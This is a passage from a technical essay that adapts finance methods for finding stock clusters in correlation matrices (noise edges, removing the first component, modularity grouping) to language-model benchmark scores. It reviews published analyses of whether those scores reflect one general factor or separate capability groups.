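There are too many possible groupings to try them all. The Louvain method, one of three search algorithms adapted for this task, starts with every stock in its own group. It moves stocks one at a time to whichever group raises the score most, then treats each group as a single unit and repeats the process. The three algorithms gave very similar groups on real stocks. In simulations with eight known groups, the procedure recovered them almost perfectly, even when the common movement and the noise were stronger than the groups' own movements. However, the simulations had 50 observations per series, while the S&P 500 data had fewer than six.

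The resulting groups are negatively correlated with one another, or at most uncorrelated. Let S(A, B) be the sum of the group part over all pairs with one stock in group A and the other in group B. In the best grouping, S(A, B) can't be positive for any two groups, because merging them would then add 2 × S(A, B) to the total within groups and raise the score. Similarly, the sum within a group can't be negative, because splitting the group into single stocks would then raise the score.

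The search for the highest score produces these negative correlations between groups, so they are not evidence that the groups are real. They also hold only for sums, and individual pairs of stocks from different groups can have positive entries. Finding groups at all is weak evidence that they are real, because the entries of the group part add up to roughly zero over the whole market. This means the procedure will nearly always find at least two groups if any component besides the first exceeds the noise edge.

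To find smaller groups, MacMahon and Garlaschelli repeat the procedure inside each group, starting from its original correlations. Within a group, the first component combines the market with whatever else the members share, so removing it leaves the finer differences between them. The Marchenko-Pastur law is unreliable for small groups, so they recommend shuffling the returns to set the noise edge there. They stop when no group can be split further.

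### Agreement with official sectors

For the S&P 500, the procedure found five groups, while the official classification has ten sectors. One group contained all the energy stocks, another all the financial stocks and a third all the information technology stocks. The fourth consisted mainly of industrial companies and sellers of non-essential consumer goods. The fifth was a mixture, but repeating the procedure within it separated it into utilities, industrials, health care, telecommunications and consumer staples. Some of the mismatches with the official sectors make sense. For example, Amazon officially belonged to a consumer sector, but it was in the technology group in 90% of the six-month periods examined.

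Later studies also found fewer groups than sectors. *Mesoscopic Structure of the Stock Market and Portfolio Optimization* (Zema, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2021) found four groups among 450 US stocks from nine sectors. *Signature-Based Community Detection for Time Series* (Gregnanin, De Smedt and colleagues, 2023) found four among 443 stocks from eleven sectors, using data up to 2023. The same paper found eleven groups with a different search algorithm, but that algorithm returned eleven for almost every matrix it was given, so the match with the number of sectors probably means little.

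Borghesi and colleagues measured the overall agreement, which these comparisons don't, and found that their groups accounted for 80% of the information in the sector labels in New York and up to 70% in London. These figures include agreement by chance, so they overstate how well the groups match the sectors. The New York comparison covered 100 stocks in 12 sectors and 20 groups. If the sectors were all the same size, and so were the groups, a random grouping would account for about 40% of the information.

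Musmeci and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance. It counts the pairs of stocks that two groupings treat alike, by putting them together in both or apart in both. The result is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They compared five clustering methods with 19 official sectors, before and after regressing each stock on the average return:

| Clustering method | Market left in | Market removed |
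|---|---|---|
| Single linkage (merges groups by their closest members) | 0.184 | 0.315 |
| Average linkage (by the average distance between members) | 0.352 | 0.480 |
| Complete linkage (by their most distant members) | 0.387 | 0.510 |
| k-medoids (gathers stocks around central ones) | 0.387 | 0.467 |
| Directed Bubble Hierarchical Tree (uses a network of the strongest correlations) | 0.419 | 0.444 |

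Removing the market improved every method, though the best agreement was only about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because each is the highest over all possible numbers of groups, and an analyst without sector labels wouldn't know how many groups to choose. For complete linkage, the best score came from 50 groups, far more than the 19 sectors.

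Removing the market doesn't always make sectors easier to see. In *Unveil stock correlation via a new tensor-based decomposition method* (2019), removing it hid the sectors in the ordinary correlation matrix but made them clearer in a matrix built with the new method. Coronnello, Tumminello and colleagues found in *Economic sector identification in a set of stocks* that several methods detected sectors but gave different information about them, and concluded that a single method might miss some of that information.

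The groups can also follow region rather than industry. Anagnostou, Squartini and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the mesoscale structure of the credit default swap market*, applied the same procedure to the prices of insurance against default by 786 companies and governments. They found three groups, one mostly European, one mostly North American and one containing most of the Asian issuers. All three included every kind of industry. Some industries stood out only when the researchers repeated the procedure within the groups, and the subgroups still matched regions better than industries.

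### Cautions from finance

The group part is not a correlation matrix, because in the invented market its entry for a stock with itself is only 0.105 instead of 1. Rescaling the group part to make these entries 1 would also give every pair of banks a correlation of 1. If the analyst removes only the first component, keeps the random part and then rescales, the correlation between two banks is 0.16. Researchers who only want to remove noise can avoid the problem. *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets* (2026) cleans the eigenvalues in a way that produces a proper correlation matrix.

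MacMahon and Garlaschelli also warn that the first component is only approximately the market. Suppose that in the invented market, a market-wide influence produces the correlation of 0.3 between sectors, and each sector's own influence adds the other 0.2 within it. Deleting the first component removes 0.405 from every correlation, which is the market's 0.3 plus about half of the sectors' 0.2. The error is worse when sectors differ in size. With 80 banks and 20 oil companies and the same correlations as before, the group part is 0.28 for two oil companies but only 0.01 for two banks, because the first component includes nearly everything that distinguished the banks. Deleting the first component of benchmark scores can cause similar distortions.

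Groups can also change over time. MacMahon and Garlaschelli found that the modularity score fell by more than half around the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when stocks moved more closely together. Most stocks stayed in the same groups, but some health care stocks were only loosely attached to larger groups such as technology and consumer staples. Zema and colleagues found that the group part's share of total variance changed less over time (a standard deviation of 5%) than the shares of the market and random parts (14% each).

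The groups also depend on the choice of data and algorithm. In *Mesoscopic Community Structure of Financial Markets Revealed by Price and Sign Fluctuations*, Almog, Besamusca and colleagues (2015) kept only the direction of each day's price change, not its size. With the Louvain method, this moved about 8% of S&P 500 stocks to different groups, compared with 22% of the stocks in London's FTSE 100 index. With another algorithm, it moved 62% of S&P 500 stocks. The researchers note that community detection has no "correct" partition.

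### How finance validates its groups

Official sectors are a useful test of the groups a method finds because they are based on what companies do and existed before the analysis. Musmeci and colleagues treat a closer match to the sectors as a sign of a better method, whereas MacMahon and Garlaschelli present the mismatches as discoveries. But if both matches and mismatches count in a method's favour, comparing its groups with the sectors can't show that it has failed.

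The second test is whether the groups help predict a portfolio's risk in later data. Zema and colleagues used four years of returns to build portfolios of 450 stocks, then compared their predicted risk with their actual risk over the next four years. The table gives the difference as a share of the predicted risk, so 0.47 means the actual risk differed from the prediction by 47%. The second and third columns show the better result from two versions, one with short selling and one without.

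| Test period | Equal amount in every stock | Lowest-risk portfolio, unfiltered correlations | Lowest-risk portfolio, group part | Group part, with equal amounts within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 2008–2011 | 4.75 | 6.65 | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 2012–2015 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Using the group part gave better predictions than unfiltered correlations in the first two periods, but worse ones in the third. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on finding groups, because investing equally in every stock did almost as well. The difference between the first and last columns is the fairest measure of what the groups add, and it favours the groups in all three periods but is small in two of them. A low number means only that the risk was predictable, so the risk itself could still have been high.

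A harder test is whether the discovered groups predict risk better than the official labels. Anagnostou and colleagues used their three groups in a model of default risk and report that it outperformed traditional models, which usually rely on regions and industries.

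## The procedure carried over to benchmark scores

Score tables need more preparation than stock returns. They have gaps, they often contain several versions of the same model, and many scores are percentages that bunch up near 100. Adapted to such tables, the whole procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose the models and benchmarks. Leave out near-copies of the same model and benchmarks on which all the models score about the same.
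2. Convert the scores to a scale without a ceiling, or to ranks.
3. Drop or fill in missing scores.
4. Standardise each benchmark and calculate the correlation matrix, its eigenvalues and its components.
5. Set the noise edge at (1 − λ₁/N)(1 + √q)², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. For small tables, set it by simulation instead.
6. Delete the first component and every component at or below the noise edge. What remains is the group part.
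7. Find the grouping for which the entries of the group part add up to the highest total within groups.
8. Repeat the analysis with other models and with other choices in steps 2 and 3, and see whether the same groups come back.

### Choosing models and preparing the scores

The choice of models can change the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of language model scores maintained by the company Hugging Face. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (a reasoning test) had a rank correlation of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 models weighted toward well-known ones, the correlation was −0.64.

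Near-copies matter because the noise edge depends on the number of independent models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) analyzes a table of 148 models and 12 benchmarks, but judging by their names, the models belong to only 96 families. Counting each family once would raise the uncorrected noise edge from 1.65 to 1.83. Epoch AI removes one kind of near-copy by merging a model's reasoning settings into a single row with its highest score on each benchmark.

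For step 2, the usual scale without a ceiling is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of questions that a model gets right. The logit is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so differences near the ceiling count for more. This is useful when a rise from 90% to 95% reflects as much progress as a much larger rise in the middle of the scale, but it also magnifies the effect of luck. On a benchmark of 100 questions, one extra correct answer can take a model from 98% to 99%, which equals a rise from 50% to 67% on the logit scale. Dropping a benchmark that nearly every model has mastered is safer than converting its scores to logits. The logit is also infinite at 0% and 100%, so the analyst has to cap such scores.

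Ranks avoid the infinite values and work for scores that aren't percentages, but they discard the size of the gaps between models. The choice may not matter much, since the overall spread of variance across components hardly changed when Wang replaced ordinary correlations with rank correlations.

Missing scores are a bigger problem. In Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, 58% of the scores are missing. Using only complete rows and columns avoids the gaps but can discard most of the data. In Epoch AI's data, which cover 588 models and 49 benchmarks, the complete block Wang found has only 32 models and 4 benchmarks.

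Another option is to calculate each correlation from whichever models have scores on both benchmarks. Different entries of the matrix then come from different sets of models, and the matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which are invalid because each eigenvalue is a variance. There is also no single T from which to calculate the noise edge.

Filling each gap with the benchmark's average score is simple but can create groups by itself. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7 and each lacks scores for a random 40% of the models. If the same models are missing from both, the correlation after filling is still 0.7, because those models sit exactly at the mean on both benchmarks and add nothing to the sums in the correlation formula. If the gaps fall independently, the correlation drops to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Benchmarks tested on the same models therefore look more alike than benchmarks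 tested on different ones. This can explain why *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, which filled its gaps this way, found groups that followed release dates.

Epoch AI uses a more careful method, keeping only models with at least eight scores and estimating each missing score from the five most similar models, with closer ones given more weight. However, this assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test. The filled-in scores can therefore exaggerate the correlations. An analyst could get a fair noise edge by deleting the same cells from shuffled tables and filling them in the same way.

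### Two kinds of noise

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the noise that comes from having too few models, which shrinks as the number of models grows.

Benchmark scores also contain noise from having too few questions, and the law doesn't cover this noise. A model that would get half of all possible questions right will score 50% on average on a 100-question benchmark, but with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variance is 100, and luck adds 25, so one-fifth of the variance in the observed scores comes from luck. If the true scores on two such benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7, the observed scores have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

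Using 1,000 questions per benchmark instead of 100 would raise the correlation to 0.68, but testing more models, even a million, would not bring it back up to 0.7. Stock returns have no close counterpart to this problem, because a closing price is recorded directly, not estimated from a sample.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce errors that affect all of it, such as those caused by an unusual answer format that some models handle badly. Kearns points out that principal component analysis, the calculation described earlier, has no separate term for such errors. They end up in the components, including those the analyst wants to interpret as abilities. Latent factor models avoid this by giving each benchmark its own error term.

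Noise in a single benchmark can also look like a cluster with one member. Suppose a table has 12 benchmarks and 148 models, and the general factor leaves 40% of the variance unexplained in each of 11 benchmarks but 80% in the twelfth because it has few questions. The twelfth benchmark then produces a component with an eigenvalue of about 0.8, above the corrected noise edge of about 0.7. A component dominated by one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a separate ability.

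### Noise edges for real tables

The uncorrected edge, (1 + √q)², varies widely among the tables that researchers have analyzed:

| Table | Benchmarks | Models | q | Uncorrected edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, all models | 6 | 4,576 | 0.001 | 1.07 |
| Two versions of that leaderboard combined, higher-scoring half of the models | 12 | 148 | 0.08 | 1.65 |
| Krakauer's five core benchmarks | 5 | 19 | 0.26 | 2.29 |
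| LiveBench (a set of seven tasks), higher-scoring half of the models | 7 | 19 | 0.37 | 2.58 |
| Epoch AI's data, as filled in by Wang | 31 | 49 | 0.63 | 3.22 |

The last edge is the least reliable because many of the entries in this table are averages that Wang used to fill gaps, so 49 overstates the amount of data.

The law also assumes a table with many models and many benchmarks. Only the Open LLM Leaderboard has many models, and it has just six benchmarks. Shuffling, which MacMahon and Garlaschelli recommend for small groups of stocks, is too strict for the components after a strong first one, so simulating tables with one common factor is better.

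The analyst first calculates each benchmark's loading by multiplying its weight in the first component by √λ₁. Each simulated score is the benchmark's loading times the model's randomly drawn general ability, plus enough independent noise to bring the total variance to 1. After simulating a thousand tables of scores, the analyst can set the noise edge at the value that the second-largest eigenvalue exceeds in only 5% of them.

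### A worked example with three groups

The correction to the noise edge matters more for benchmarks than for most stock markets. Suppose 148 models are scored on 12 benchmarks in three groups of four, such as mathematics, coding and images, with true correlations of 0.7 within groups and 0.5 between them.

These correlations are realistic. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on 24 biology tasks and found average rank correlations of 0.75 between tasks in the same part of its test and 0.53 between tasks in different parts. When the researchers randomly reassigned tasks to parts, a gap this large was very rare (p = 0.0005). They warn that 18 models are too few to rank individual pairs of tasks, but the test of the overall gap needs less data because the parts were fixed in advance.

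The example has three different eigenvalues:

- The first component gives all 12 benchmarks equal weight. Each benchmark has a correlation of 1 with itself, 0.7 with three others and 0.5 with eight, so the eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.5 = 7.1.
- Two components separate the groups. One of them can have positive weights for mathematics, equal negative weights for coding and 0 for images. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and so is the other's.
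- The remaining nine components only contrast benchmarks within the same group. Their eigenvalues are all 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Together, they add up to 7.1 + 2 × 1.1 + 9 × 0.3 = 12, the number of benchmarks.

The uncorrected noise edge is 1.65, and both group components fall below it. An analyst using this edge would conclude that the table contains only one general factor and noise, although the data were built with three groups. Because the first component accounts for 59% of the variance, the noise variance can be lowered to 1 − 7.1/12 = 0.41. This brings the edge down to 0.67, below both group components.

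These are the eigenvalues that unlimited data would give. In a sample of 148 models, chance would typically push the two equal eigenvalues apart, to roughly 1.2 and 1.0, but both would still lie between the two edges. Ordinary parallel analysis would also reject them, because the second-largest eigenvalue of a shuffled table of this size is about 1.4.

Ignoring such sampling errors, the uncorrected rule would need about 5,000 models to keep the group components, while the corrected rule would need about 30. Components that pass the edge can still have inaccurate weights. The earlier formula for squared overlap implies that the estimated group components would have an overlap of about 0.82 with the true ones for 30 models and 0.96 for 148.

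If the benchmarks also have the question noise described above, the correlations fall to 0.56 and 0.40. The group eigenvalues barely change, from 1.1 to 1.08, but the nine smallest rise from 0.3 to 0.44. With this noise from having too few questions, the corrected rule requires about 60 models instead of 30.

Sometimes no number of models is enough for the uncorrected rule. Its edge is always above 1, so a group component with a true eigenvalue below 1 can't pass except by luck. For equal groups of k benchmarks, with a correlation of w within groups and b between them, the group eigenvalue is

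1 + (k − 1)w − kb.

This exceeds 1 only if w/b is greater than k/(k − 1). For groups of four, correlations within groups must be more than a third higher than those between groups, and for pairs they must be more than twice as high. The example only just meets this condition, since 0.7 is 40% higher than 0.5.

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. With these medians, groups of four benchmarks have an eigenvalue of 0.65, and only groups of eight or more would ever exceed 1. The corrected rule would detect the groups of four given data on about 40 models. The same objection applies to the Kaiser criterion, a common rule that keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1.

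### Recovering the groups

With the corrected edge, the correlations in the example split into these parts:

| Pair | First component | Group part | Random part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.7 |
| Different groups | 0.59 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A benchmark with itself | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1 |

(The rows don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

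In the group part, every pair from the same group has a positive entry and every pair from different groups has a negative one. The three original groups therefore give the highest possible total within groups:

| Grouping | Total within groups |
|---|---|
| The three original groups | 8.8 |
| One group split into two pairs | 7.3 |
| One benchmark moved to the wrong group | 7.0 |
| Two groups merged | 5.9 |
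| Every benchmark on its own | 2.2 |
| All 12 benchmarks together | 0 |

Each total counts every pair twice, once in each order, and includes each benchmark's entry with itself.

With hundreds of stocks, finding the best grouping requires a search algorithm that may miss it. Twelve benchmarks can be grouped in only 4,213,597 ways, so a computer can check them all. This guarantees finding the best grouping for the measured correlations, but those correlations are still uncertain.

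### Which steps researchers have applied to real scores

No published study appears to have run the complete finance procedure on benchmark scores, but several have carried out parts of it.

Wang's use of the noise edge comes closest to this procedure. The edge was 1.24 for 6 benchmarks and 458 models, and 1.44 for 12 benchmarks and 295 models. Exactly one eigenvalue exceeded the edge in each table. Comparing the results with 1,000 shuffles of each benchmark's scores gave the same count.

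Both methods leave the noise variance at 1, so they can't be used to determine whether there are groups beneath the general factor. The spread of eigenvalues that Wang reports implies that the first component of the 12-benchmark table carried about two-thirds of the variance. The corrected edge would then be slightly below 0.5. A second component with an eigenvalue of 1 would be nearly three times the average of the other eigenvalues after the first, but it would still fall below the uncorrected edge and be treated as noise. Wang treats the count as a lower limit on the number of dimensions, which is safer than taking it as the actual number.

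The number of eigenvalues that exceed those of shuffled data also depends on which models are included. It rose from one to two when Wang kept only the higher-scoring half of the 295 models. Selecting models by their average score makes them more alike in general ability, which weakens the first component and leaves more variance for the others. No eigenvalue passed a similar test in the LiveBench table of 7 tasks and 19 models, which was too small to confirm a general factor, let alone clusters of capabilities.

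Sha and Zhao use the Marchenko-Pastur law differently, as a baseline for effective dimensionality. This measure is 1 if one component carries all the variance and N if all components carry the same amount. For random data, whose eigenvalues have a variance of N/T, it equals NT/(N + T). With N = 6 benchmarks and T = 4,576 models, that is 5.99, while the observed value was 1.7. The scores are therefore far from random, but a strong general factor alone could produce this result, so it gives no information about groups.

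For individual benchmarks, Sha and Zhao also counted components by shuffling. In a table of 1,140 programming tasks and 153 models, eight components exceeded the noise level, the eighth by only 3%. The researchers then randomly split the models in half 50 times. Only the first component clearly reappeared in both halves, and the second did so marginally. The procedure needs the checks in step 8 because a component can exceed the noise level without being reproducible.

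Two other studies used parallel analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 benchmarks and kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. If the researchers compared ordinary eigenvalues with random ones, a second component would have needed an eigenvalue of about 1.3 to be kept, more than half of the 2.5 left after the first. Epoch AI found a first component with about half the variance and a second that was borderline compared with random data. Correcting the noise variance would roughly halve the threshold for the second component, making it look stronger, but Epoch AI filled in some scores from similar models, which could have inflated that component.

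Most of the studies that group benchmarks skip the filtering. Sha and Zhao clustered the 20 categories of a test of function calling, in which models have to use software tools correctly, and found seven groups without removing the general factor. They measured the distance between two categories as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation, so a strong negative correlation brings categories as close together as a strong positive one. This would be a mistake after removing the first component, because negative correlations then separate the groups. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* also left the general factor in. Its final version compared two benchmarks by the average difference between models' standardised scores on them, which avoids having to fill in missing scores but can be based on very few models.

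Krakauer removed the first component from data on five benchmarks and 19 models, then identified two groups by inspecting the remaining correlations. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the full procedure, but it did not filter out random noise or use a grouping algorithm.

| Study | Noise edge | First component removed | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Marchenko-Pastur law and shuffling, uncorrected | No | None |
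| Sha and Zhao, function calling | None | No | Hierarchical clustering |
| Epoch AI | Parallel analysis | No | None |
| *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* | None | No | Three clustering algorithms |
| Krakauer | Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis, not used to filter the correlations | Yes | By inspection |

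## The view that scores are one general factor plus noise

In its pure form, this view describes a model's standardised score on a benchmark with two terms:

score = a × g + e.

Here g is the model's general ability, a is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on g), and e is a remainder specific to that benchmark, made up of luck and quirks of the test. On this view, the remainders of different benchmarks are unrelated, so there are no capability clusters to find, and a perfect filter would leave nothing in the group part.

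If only g connects two benchmarks, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For any four benchmarks, it follows that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄,

because both sides multiply the same four loadings. In the worked example with three groups, two mathematics and two coding benchmarks break this rule: the correlations within the groups give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and those between them give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

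Few researchers defend the view that scores are only one general factor plus noise. Epoch AI calls general capability plus noise "a pretty good approximation", but it also describes a weaker second component that it links to Anthropic's Claude models.

### The size of the first component

Epoch AI's analysis, from around the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, covers an unusually wide range of tests. It starts from the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. Scores predicted from a model's index alone matched its actual scores very well. This is partly because the index also estimates how hard each benchmark is, and all models do badly on the hardest ones. Component analysis is a stricter test because it uses only the differences between models.

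For the component analysis, Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later, converted percentage scores to logits and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of the sum of squared weights, with weights from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. They include tests of science, mathematics, programming, games and computer-aided design. This variety is more informative than the positive signs, which positive correlations guarantee. The component describes the remaining benchmarks less well, including tests of computer use and video understanding. The second component was borderline, and later ones were no larger than those in random data.

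*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a stronger general factor in a less varied set of tests. It used factor analysis, which explains only the variance that benchmarks share and leaves each benchmark its own remainder. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had a loading of 0.93. If one factor explains all the shared variance, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench should correlate at 0.94 × 0.93 = 0.87, although they have little subject matter in common.

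A general factor should also affect tests that developers haven't prepared for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual benchmark, absent from the training data, correlates with general capability. It adds that outsiders can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual because they don't know what the models were trained on.

The neuropsychological study comes close to such a check. It used adapted versions of three tests made for people: abstract pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens and a card-sorting game with changing rules. Across ten models, the combined result correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the result for pattern puzzles shown as images correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, and a true correlation of 0.6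 could still produce a result of 0.09.

### Why parallel analysis keeps finding one factor

Ordinary parallel analysis is too strict for components that follow a strong first one, and in some of these studies a second component could not have passed. In Krakauer's table of five benchmarks and 19 models, the second eigenvalue needed to exceed 1.48, but all four eigenvalues after the first add up to only about 0.5.

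Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face in March 2024 and cut the list to 591, mainly by removing near-copies. The 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human intelligence. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but a one-factor statistical model fitted the data poorly. Its Tucker-Lewis index, a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect model and should be at least 0.95, was 0.81.

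Their correlations also break the rule for four benchmarks. HellaSwag and Winogrande, two tests of common sense and language, have a correlation of 0.95, and two sets of mathematics questions have a correlation of 0.73. The product of these correlations is 0.69. Pairing HellaSwag with one mathematics set (0.45) and Winogrande with the other (0.73) gives a product of 0.33. With 591 models, sampling error can't explain such a large difference. A curved relation between scores on easy and hard tests could explain some of it, so the difference doesn't establish that the benchmarks measure separate abilities.

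Ilić and Gignac fitted a bifactor model, in which each score can reflect a general factor, a group factor and a remainder specific to that test. The fit was acceptable, with an index of 0.98. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected four group factors but found one, which connected the tests of knowledge and reading. They also had to let the remainders of three pairs of tests correlate, so the two factors didn't explain everything those tests shared. Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, so a broader set might have had a weaker general factor and more group factors.

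### The general factor over time

Much of the correlation between benchmarks could come from progress alone, since newer models are better at almost everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed the differences from the line. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K, a test of school mathematics) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in a benchmark's scores. Removing the effect of release date lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% for the 19 models. All ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71.

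So the general factor reflects more than steady improvement over time. The rest could still come from differences in model size and training budget, because developers release large and small models at the same time. That would be compatible with a single factor, but the factor would measure resources as much as ability.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a drop in the share of variance that the first component explained on the five benchmarks, from 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as developers stopped all building ever larger models. He takes the match between this 77% and the 77% left after removing the time trend as confirmation.

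The 15-percentage-point difference between the two shares could plausibly be due to chance, since each period has only seven models. If the models were random draws from a normal distribution in which all benchmarks correlate equally, the difference would have a standard error of about 12 points.

For the period after September 2024, only four models had scores on the four benchmarks in that comparison. The first component's share was 64%, and Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88. These figures are incompatible, because the first two eigenvalues would add up to more than 4, which is the total for four standardised benchmarks. The likely cause is a formula that inflates eigenvalues in small samples, and correcting for it gives a second eigenvalue of about 1.4. Random scores would often produce a similar value, since four models allow at most three nonzero eigenvalues, which average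 1.33. Krakauer treats this last period as descriptive. The data show a dominant first component up to late 2024, but they do not establish that its share fell afterwards.

### Effective dimensionality

The first component's share says nothing about how the remaining variance is spread. Effective dimensionality takes all the eigenvalues into account:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²).

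The invented table of mathematics, coding and image scores has eigenvalues of 2.34, 0.46 and 0.20, so its participation ratio is 9/5.73, or 1.57 out of a possible 3.

If the scores are standardised, the same number follows directly from the correlations. The eigenvalues add up to N, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation matrix. Effective dimensionality is therefore

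N / (1 + (N − 1)c),

where c is the average squared correlation between different benchmarks. In random data c is about 1/T, which gives almost exactly the baseline that Sha and Zhao use, NT/(N + T).

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has questions in 14 subjects, from biology to economics. The average correlation between subjects is 0.95, so a model's score in one subject closely predicts its scores in the others. The formula gives 14/(1 + 13 × 0.95²) = 1.1, the value that Sha and Zhao report. With the 47 models in their question-level data, the value would be nearly 11 if the subjects were unrelated. The subjects' shared question format could contribute to the correlation.

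The effective dimensionality of the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, 1.7, is fairly stable, ranging from 1.5 to 2.2 in seven subsets of the models. It varies with the models' strength and rises again among the best. MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, correlate at 0.96, and leaving out MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Leaving out IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changes it by 0.30.

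A single factor that gave all six benchmarks a correlation of 0.72 with each other would also produce an effective dimensionality of 1.7, so the value isn't a count of abilities. A higher value doesn't indicate more groups, either. The 12 benchmarks in the worked example form three groups and have an effective dimensionality of 2.68, while 12 benchmarks with a single factor and the same average correlation have a value of 2.74. The measure shows how much of the difference between models one number can capture, but it can't show that the rest is noise.

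### Giving every model the same preparation

If a single ability drives all scores, benchmarks should agree more once other influences are removed. One influence is practice. A model that has trained on many questions like a benchmark's will score higher on it than its general ability suggests. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this prediction by giving every model the same practice.

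They used 61 openly available models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks each had at least 1,000 training questions. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on the training questions and then gave it the test questions. This required 1,464 trained copies.

| | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
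| Average tau between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| First component's share of variance | 70% | 86% |
| Second component's share | 13% | 7% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

When the researchers removed a suspected cause of disagreement, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average shortfall from perfect agreement halved, from 0.48 to 0.24. This increase is better evidence for a general factor than a high correlation alone. The models were the same before and after, so their wide range of sizes can't explain the increase.

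The extra training might have created the agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before that training by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. For models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the training (an average tau of 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was weaker (0.51).

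A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), replaced the training questions with reinforcement learning that needs no training data. This method also made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar. This suggests that some models already had the required ability but were unfamiliar with the task.

Zhang and colleagues describe the scores after training as essentially one-dimensional, but the remainder is too large to be only noise. If the scores were standardised, a component with 7% of the variance across 24 benchmarks would have an eigenvalue of 1.7. The corrected noise edge, which is roughly the largest eigenvalue expected from noise alone, is 0.14 × (1 + √(24/61))², or about 0.37, for 61 models. Many of the models are closely related, which reduces the effective sample size, but even with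 20 independent models the edge would be only about 0.6. A single unusually noisy benchmark is also unlikely to explain the component, because each standardised benchmark has a total variance of 1, which is less than 1.7.

Their figures even show a possible mathematics cluster. Before the training, the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 with each other and average taus of 0.52 to 0.64 with the other categories. After it, these rose to 0.84 and 0.66 to 0.77. Equal preparation therefore made mathematics look more separate, although a single pair of benchmarks is weak evidence.

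The method also can't be used on many of the models and benchmarks that matter most, because some companies don't let outsiders train their models and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

### The effect of filled-in scores

Epoch AI's analysis has a weakness of its own, because filling gaps from similar models can itself strengthen the first component.

Suppose general ability accounts for half the variance of every benchmark, so any two benchmarks correlate at 0.5. Half the scores are missing at random, and the analyst fills each gap with the average score of five other models that have the same general ability. Averaging keeps the part of the score due to general ability but cuts the variance of the rest to a fifth. The variance of each benchmark therefore falls from 1 to 0.8. The covariance between benchmarks stays at 0.5, so their correlation rises to 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. With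 20 benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance rises from 53% to 64%.

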